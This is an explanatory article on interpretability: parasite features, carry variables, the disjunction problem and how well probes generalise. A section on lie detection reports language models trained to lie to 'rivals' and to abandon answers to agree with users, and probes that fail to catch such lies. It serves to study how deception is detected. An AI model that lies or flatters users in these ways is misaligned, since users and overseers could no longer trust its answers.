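In experiments on a one-billion-parameter Pythia model, the researchers combined a rotation with a linear change to just two of the resulting values. With this addition, gender strongly controlled the verb in new sentences, while rotations alone had a weaker and less consistent effect. But in GPT-2 Medium, rotations alone did just as well. At the best layer, either kind of map raised the odds of the intended verb form about twelvefold.

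They also trained a map to make the subject of a review control its sentiment. In a sentence such as "The concert was impressive and rewarding", the adjectives should determine whether the model continues with "positive" or "negative". Swapping between a food subject and an entertainment subject still raised the odds of the intended answer about 37-fold on average, in a test with nouns and adjectives that had not occurred in training. Success on new words therefore does not rule out a parasite feature.

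### The dispute over unused directions

Researchers had already disagreed about a similar problem. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking For?* (2024), Makelov, Lange, Geiger and Nanda described an "interpretability illusion" that arises from combining two directions. One separates the inputs but lies in the null space of the later computation, so it has no effect on the output. The other can change the output but is dormant, meaning it doesn't vary with the inputs in ordinary runs. Swapping values along a direction that combines the two activates the dormant one, and Makelov and his co-authors argued that the resulting effect doesn't reveal how the model works.

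Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues, including Geiger, replied in the same year that using the null space is not a fault in itself. Suppose a network stores a variable $x$, which is $1$ or $-1$, in two neurons as $(x, x)$, and the next layer uses only the first neuron. The natural direction for $x$ is halfway between the two axes, so part of it lies along the second neuron, which the next layer doesn't use. A swap along this direction changes $(-1, -1)$ to $(1, 1)$, exactly as if the network had received the other input.

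If the network instead stores $x$ as $(0, x)$, swapping along the same direction from $(0, 1)$ into $(0, -1)$ produces $(1, 0)$. The first neuron is 0 in every ordinary run, but the swap sets it to 1, which changes the output. Both swaps use the null space, but only this one creates a new link between $x$ and the output. Telling the cases apart requires checking whether the neuron that affects the output varies with $x$ in ordinary runs.

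Sutter and colleagues regard the illusion as a special case of a parasite feature. In the general case, neither direction has to be unused. For example, gender affects pronouns, and the direction that controls the verb is active for plural subjects, so a search for null spaces or dormant directions could miss the problem. They hold that joining two causally unrelated directions is misleading either way, but acknowledge that "unrelated" is hard to define for a deep network. They suggest that two directions may be unrelated if their properties have nothing to do with each other in the training data, or if moving along one direction does not affect how the model responds to the other.

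### The carried one in addition

Nobody would seriously propose that a subject's gender determines its verb's number, so a parasite feature for that claim is harmless. Two-digit addition is a more troubling case because the proposed algorithm is plausible. It adds the ones digits and the tens digits separately, and a carry variable records whether the sum of the ones digits exceeds 9. For $27 + 64 = 91$ the carry is 1, and for $18 + 11 = 29$ it is 0. Replacing the first problem's carry with the second's should change the output from 91 to 81.

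Llama 3.1 8B solves more than 99 per cent of such problems, but earlier work using rotations had failed to find the carry variable in it. The slightly more flexible maps produced the right outputs after swaps. Without further tests, it would look as if they had found a carry feature that rotations had missed.

The researchers then removed the two dimensions they had found with the map and let the model add as usual. Its accuracy fell from 99.1 to 98.8 per cent. When they removed random pairs of dimensions instead, accuracy averaged 99.12 per cent. If the digits are random, 45 per cent of two-digit additions involve a carry from the ones digits, so removing the model's only carry variable should have lowered accuracy far more. The small drop is not conclusive, because other parts of a network can compensate for a removal.

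In a second test, the researchers moved activations to many points in the plane formed by the two dimensions and recorded the model's output at each. Problems with and without a carry differed along one diagonal, while the output changed along the perpendicular one. Ordinary problems all lay in a region where the output stayed the same. The arrangement was different for a genuine variable, whether a verb's subject is singular or plural. Singular subjects already lay in the region where the model outputs singular verbs, and plural subjects lay in the region where it outputs plural verbs.

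The researchers then changed the algorithm, training new maps so that swapping the carry would change the sum by a number from 1 to 9 instead of by 10. With 7, for example, the swap into $27 + 64$ should change the answer from 91 to 84. These maps reached at least 96.6 per cent accuracy for every number, although none of the nine algorithms is a sensible way to add. A high accuracy for 10 is therefore weak evidence that the model carries as people do. The model may still represent the carry in a non-linear form, but finding it would require even more flexible maps, which could produce a match whether or not the model uses the carry.

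## Errors and predictions on new inputs

Researchers could fit maps to nine wrong ways of adding about as well as to the right one, so they learned little from the good fit. A label on a single feature is equally uninformative if we widen the label to cover every input that activates the feature, because no activation can then count as an error. For example, the label "harbour" was widened to include airports and hotel lobbies.

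Baker and colleagues distinguish three senses of "represents". The weakest, carrying information, does not allow for error either. According to *Is there a future for AI without representation?* (2025), this is because information, unlike a representation, is always true.

### Dogs, foxes and the disjunction problem

Suppose a farmer trains an image network to open a gate only for dogs. Ines tests one of its features on 1,000 photographs from the gate camera. The feature is active on all 500 photographs of dogs and all 50 photographs of foxes, and the foxes all came at dusk. It is inactive on the other 450, which show cats, hens, people or an empty yard. Ines calls it a dog feature that makes mistakes in bad light, while Tom calls it a dog-or-fox feature that makes no mistakes.

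*The Concept of Representation in ML* (Landau and Keren, 2026) describes a horse in poor light that triggers the brain state dogs usually trigger. If a state represents whatever causes it, then this one represents "dog or horse in poor light", and responding to the horse is not a mistake. The philosopher Jerry Fodor called this the disjunction problem, because logicians call a statement with "or" a disjunction. Causation alone also doesn't explain why the state should represent the dog rather than the reflected light or the image on the retina, which come between the dog and the brain state in the chain of causes.

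Measuring information doesn't help Ines. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, uses mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For the feature $F$ and a label $Z$ it is

$$I(F; Z) = H(Z) - H(Z \mid F),$$

where $H(Z)$ is the uncertainty about the label in bits, and $H(Z \mid F)$ is what remains once we know whether the feature is active. Half the photographs show a dog, so for "dog" $H(Z) = 1$. If the feature is inactive, there is certainly no dog. If it is active, 500 of 550 photographs show one, which leaves about 0.44 bits of uncertainty. The feature therefore carries $1 - 0.55 \times 0.44 \approx 0.76$ bits about dogs. For "dog or fox" no uncertainty remains, and the figure is 0.99 bits.

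A label that lists exactly the cases on which the feature is active gets the highest possible score. Anyone who ranks labels by information will always prefer the label that cannot be wrong.

### Harding's three criteria

Harding, one of Geiger's co-authors on causal abstraction, proposed in 2023 that a pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- **Information.** The activations carry information about the property. A researcher can check this by training a probe and testing it on new examples.
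- **Use.** The system uses that information for its task. If someone removes the information and leaves everything else alone, the output should get worse in the way one would expect.
- **Misrepresentation.** The activations can be wrong about an input. If someone corrects them on such an input, the output should improve.

Both "dog" and "dog or fox" meet the information criterion, and arguably the use criterion too. If Ines ablates the feature, the gate stays shut for dogs, which is the failure we would expect under either label. The gate also stays shut for foxes, which fits Tom's label, "dog or fox", although the farmer would consider that an improvement rather than a failure.

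To test whether the feature misrepresents a fox as a dog, Ines can take a photograph of a fox and set the feature to the value it usually has when there is no dog. If the gate now stays shut, the network does its job better, which suggests that the feature had misrepresented the fox. Tom has no errors to correct in these 1,000 photographs, but Harding requires only that error be possible. Under Tom's label, "dog or fox", the feature would be in error if it were active on a badger or inactive on a fox at midday. The label "whatever activates this feature" fails Harding's requirement because it makes error impossible.

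The correction is an improvement only because the farmer wants to keep foxes out. If a naturalist used the same network to count dogs and foxes together, the correction would make the output worse. Harding takes the task as given, so the criteria can show that the feature misrepresents foxes relative to the farmer's task, but not why that task is the one that matters. Harding also treats the tests as ideals that experiments can only approach, because nobody can check every property that an intervention might disturb.

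Yetman gives a different list of conditions, which does not include the possibility of error. A state represents a property if it carries information about the property, the system can exploit that information, doing so enables robust behaviour related to the property, and the state plays a causal role in producing that behaviour. Behaviour is robust if it would persist under small changes in circumstances, including changes that never happen. These conditions exclude many cases. For example, a map of Toronto carries information about the ink at the factory that printed it, but it doesn't represent the ink, because nobody who navigates by the map does anything related to the ink. However, the conditions seem to allow both readings of the gate feature, because a gate that reliably opens for dogs and for foxes behaves robustly towards dogs and also towards dogs-or-foxes.

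### What could make it a dog feature

Ruth Millikan and Fred Dretske hold that what a state represents depends on its function, and Millikan holds that this function depends on the state's history. On her view, if training kept the gate feature because it helped to let dogs in, the feature represents dogs, and it is in error when it activates on a fox, however often that happens.

The best-known objection is Donald Davidson's Swampman, an exact copy of a human being produced by accident when lightning strikes a swamp. Because the copy has no history, its brain states would represent nothing, even though they work just like the original's. Similarly, if a random number generator happened to produce a file identical to the farmer's network, the new file's features would have no content, even though no experiment could tell the two files apart.

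A more practical objection concerns the training data. If the farmer trained the network without any photographs of foxes, a dog detector and a dog-or-fox detector would have earned the same reward. A defender can't justify choosing "dog" by replying that only photographs of dogs actually led to a reward, because every one of those dogs was also a four-legged animal with a pointed muzzle.

Nicholas Shea doesn't require a long history. As Landau and Keren explain, he accepts that Swampman would have no settled content at first, but holds that Swampman would acquire it by interacting with the world and learning from feedback. Design and training can give a state its function in the same way. For Shea, it also matters how later parts of the system use the state. In the farmer's network, the later part opens the gate. Interpreting the state as "dog" explains why the network succeeds when a dog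 arrives and fails when a fox does. Interpreting it as "dog or fox" predicts equally well when the gate will open, but doesn't explain why some of the openings are failures.

Yetman objects to making representation depend on success. Someone who holds a map of Toronto with its compass rose pointing the wrong way, and takes only half the turns it shows, will reliably get lost, but the map is still a map of Toronto. The objection seems weaker for features than for maps, because a map gets its content from its makers, however a particular reader uses it, while the only user of a feature is the rest of its network. A harder problem for Shea's view may be that many parts of a language model use the same feature, and they need not all use it in the same way.

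On Cameron Buckner's theory, what a state represents depends on the system's future instead of its past. Roughly, the state represents what the system would come to track better as it corrected its own mistakes. If the gate network keeps learning and loses reward each time it admits a fox, the feature will gradually stop activating on foxes, so on this theory it already represents dogs. This explains error well in a system that is still learning, but many networks have fixed weights once their developers release them. How the feature would change with more training depends on the feedback. The farmer's feedback would push it towards "dog" and the naturalist's towards "dog or fox".

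If the training photographs included foxes, and the network lost reward whenever it opened the gate for one, all three theories support the reading "dog". If the photographs included no foxes, the theories can support different readings, and even the full training record might not resolve the disagreement between Ines and Tom.

Landau and Keren use the disjunction problem to argue against the Platonic Representation Hypothesis of Huh and colleagues (2024). As models grow, they increasingly represent the same inputs as similar, even when some models process text and others images. Huh and colleagues suggest that this happens because the models all approximate one underlying reality. Landau and Keren reply that a shared pattern of similarities doesn't determine what any state represents. For example, two gate networks could match on the similarity of every pair of photographs while both treated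 foxes at dusk as dogs. They also cite a 2026 analysis by Gröger and colleagues, which found that larger models have more opportunities to match by chance. Many of the reported effects disappeared after a correction for this, though some agreement at a more local level remained.

### Two labels that agree throughout training

Research on lie detection has a close parallel to a training set without foxes. In *The Truth Was Never Gone*, Jayabahu (2026) had language models play a game in which the prompt states a secret bit, 0 or 1, and an ally or a rival asks for it. The model should tell an ally the truth and a rival the opposite. In conversations with allies, the true bit is always the answer the game prescribes, so "truth" and "prescribed answer" are equally good labels for a probe trained only on those conversations.

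In conversations with rivals, the prescribed answer is the opposite of the truth, so a probe with an AUC of $a$ for one has an AUC of $1 - a$ for the other. Jayabahu trained Gemma 2 9B until it lied in every rival conversation in the test. At the last layer, the probe trained on conversations with allies then had an average AUC of 0.006 for the truth in rival conversations, and therefore 0.994 for the prescribed answer.

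A probe trained on both kinds of conversation recovered the true bit from the same activations with an AUC of 1.000, so the activations still contained the truth, though possibly only as a copy of the bit in the prompt. The probe had about twice as many training examples, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the improvement came from separating the labels. Someone who trusted the label "truth" might instead conclude that the model had hidden or lost the truth.

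The agreement in training did not determine which property a probe would follow. Two other models learned to always give rivals the same answer, whatever the bit was, and in those models the probes trained on allies had AUCs of 0.815 and 0.969 for the truth. In Llama 3.1 8B, Jayabahu compared two probes that were both perfect on new conversations with allies, but on the same rival conversations one scored 0.080 and the other 0.986.

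### New topics, formats and languages

A probe can succeed on new topics by detecting something other than the intended concept. *Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained on lies about geography perfectly separated lies from honest answers about science and history. Each subject had only 12 facts, and the lies in all three shared a template, which the probe may have learned to recognise. The experiment did not test the probe on lies in a different format.

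Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026), in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with claims about definitions, empirical facts, logic, fiction and ethics. A probe trained on any one of these types of claim worked well on the others, but the probes failed on two kinds of lying. In one, the model abandoned its own earlier answer to agree with a user who claimed expertise. In the other, the prompt told the model to pretend to be dishonest, so that a true statement went against what the user expected. The AUC was about 0.55, barely better than guessing.

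A single probe trained on all the kinds did well on every one of them. Ying and colleagues conclude that the model has a general truth direction, which narrower training fails to find. Poor transfer indeed doesn't rule one out, but the combined probe had seen examples of every kind, so its success doesn't test whether it would detect a new kind of lie. Steering along directions specific to one kind of truth raised the model's confidence in correct answers, while steering along the general direction slightly lowered performance. By Harding's use criterion, the case for calling the general direction the model's representation of truth is still weak.

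Transfer also varies between models. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) trained probes to predict whether a model's answer was correct, and compared them with a baseline that always guesses the more common outcome. In Llama, the probes beat this baseline by an average of 18.9 percentage points on the dataset they were trained on and 15.2 on other datasets. In Gemma and Qwen, the probes did worse than the baseline on average on other datasets.

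Probes can also become less accurate when the input format changes. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* reports that a truth probe trained on bare statements can perform poorly in a chat. *From Signals to Transfer* (2026) found that probes for a model's uncertainty lost accuracy when the task changed between answering questions, verifying statements and choosing from a list. Probes that used raw activations lost much of their advantage over ones that used simpler statistics. The probes for language learners' proficiency in *Multilingual Embedding Probes Fail to Generalize Across Learner Corpora* showed a similar loss, beating a baseline that used only the lengths of texts, sentences and words by 0.141 on familiar collections but by 0.043 on new ones.

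Karne (2026), in *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, tested the labels of sparse autoencoder latents with Serbian, which is written in both Latin and Cyrillic letters. Fixed rules convert one script into the other, so the same sentence can appear in both with no change of wording or meaning. Karne started with 300 sentences and selected latents in Gemma 3 27B that were active on both an English sentence and a Russian paraphrase of it. Their labels described subjects, such as "political leaders" or "diseases and conditions". If a label is right, the latent should also be active on other versions of the sentence. The table shows how often latents in layer 53 were inactive on these other versions.

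| Version of the sentence | Latent inactive |
|---|---|
| English, reworded | 7.3% |
| Russian | 15.4% |
| Serbian, Latin script | 25.6% |
| Serbian, Cyrillic script | 34.6% |

The selection favoured latents that work in English and Russian, so the measured gap between those languages and Serbian may be too large. This bias doesn't affect the gap between the two Serbian scripts, which differences in meaning can't explain. Karne suggests that the model saw less Serbian Cyrillic in training. The test also read only the last token of each sentence, so it might have missed latents that were active earlier.

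Deciding whether these misses are errors raises the disjunction problem in reverse, because the narrower description "political leaders, except in some Cyrillic sentences" would fit the latent without any misses. One could apply Harding's misrepresentation test by restoring the latent's missing activity and checking whether the model then answers questions about the sentence better. If it doesn't, another latent might already have supplied the information.

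### Predicting a model's mistakes

A concept label can also be supported by predicting when a model will make errors. In *Internal Causal Mechanisms Robustly Predict Language Model Out-of-Distribution Behaviors*, Huang, Tao and colleagues (2025) tested this on Llama 3 8B Instruct with five tasks. The model had to decide whether a price lay between two limits, complete a sentence with the right one of two names, recall facts, answer multiple-choice questions and follow an instruction.

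For each task, they started with an algorithm proposed in earlier work and used distributed alignment search on familiar inputs to find where the network stored the algorithm's variables. In the task with names, one variable records whether the answer is the first or the second name. They then took an unfamiliar input, copied its value for the variable into runs on familiar inputs that the model had answered correctly, and checked whether the outputs changed as the algorithm implied. If the copied value was "second", the model should now answer each familiar input with the second name in that input. The more reliably the outputs matched the algorithm, the more likely they judged the model to be right about the unfamiliar input.

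The unfamiliar inputs involved the same task but differed in a detail irrelevant to it. For example, a different currency format lowered the model's accuracy on prices from 96 to 91 per cent, and names from another language lowered its accuracy on names from 98 to 83 per cent. Huang and colleagues used equal numbers of right and wrong answers for the test and reported the results as AUCs.

| Method | Prices, familiar | Prices, new currency format | Names, familiar | Names, new language |
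|---|---|---|---|---|
| Copying the variable | 0.907 | 0.856 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| The model's confidence in its output | 0.793 | 0.631 | 0.935 | 0.767 |
| Probe on the prompt's last token | 0.955 | 0.627 | 0.822 | 0.607 |

The probe was the best of the three on familiar prices but lost most of its accuracy when the currency format changed. Copying the variable gave the best predictions in eight of the ten unfamiliar settings and raised the average AUC by about 14 per cent over earlier methods.

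The method depends on starting with a good algorithm. On familiar multiple-choice questions, it scored 0.785, compared with 0.810 for the model's own confidence. Those questions range from law to algebra and share little except their format, so the proposed algorithm leaves out most of what the model must do to answer them.

These predictions supplement the swapping tests that researchers use to match networks with algorithms. Huang and colleagues found that variables that scored well on swaps generally predicted correctness better, but some in early layers passed the swapping test and still predicted correctness poorly. They suggest that when two candidates do equally well on swaps, researchers prefer the one that better predicts the model's mistakes.

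Interventions may not always be necessary. Kaufmann, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Causation Does Not Imply Correlation*, studied small models that classified strings of brackets by an ambiguous rule. They could predict the models' behaviour on new kinds of string by observing attention patterns, without intervening. The task was a toy one, but the result is a reason to judge a method by its predictions rather than by whether it intervenes.

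### Writing the prediction down first

Ines and Tom can settle part of their dispute with new photographs. All 50 foxes were photographed at dusk, and Ines thinks the feature tracks dogs and activated on the foxes because the dim light hid their colour. If so, other animals of about that size should also activate it in dim light. Tom thinks the feature activates on foxes because they are foxes. Before running the network, they each write down how many of 100 new photographs of each kind they expect to activate the feature.

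| New photographs | Ines: "dog", with errors in dim light | Tom: "dog or fox" | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Foxes at midday | at most 10 | at least 90 | 4 |
| Badgers and lambs at dusk | at least 50 | at most 10 | 63 |
| Unfamiliar breeds of dog at midday | at least 90 | at least 90 | 96 |

Ines's test includes photographs of dogs because a feature that became inactive on any unfamiliar input would also be inactive on foxes at midday. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes this problem in sparse autoencoders, where few false alarms on unfamiliar inputs can accompany much worse detection on familiar ones. It also reports that latents that accurately detect a new concept may cover only part of it, so Ines should use photographs of many breeds.

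These results rule out Tom's "dog or fox". He could narrow it to "dog, or fox at dusk", which fits the results for foxes at midday but not those for badgers and lambs. Even if he added those to his list, it would give no prediction for a young deer at dusk, whereas Ines's explanation does. If the feature had been active on 92 of the foxes at midday, Ines would have had the failed prediction, and because she had written it down, any attempt to explain the failure away would have been easy to spot.

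This kind of test can't distinguish "dog" with errors in dim light from "anything that looks like a dog to this camera", because both labels predict the same activity. Only the feature's task, training or use could favour one over the other. The farmer can still decide to lock up the hens before dusk, since both labels predict the errors in dim light.
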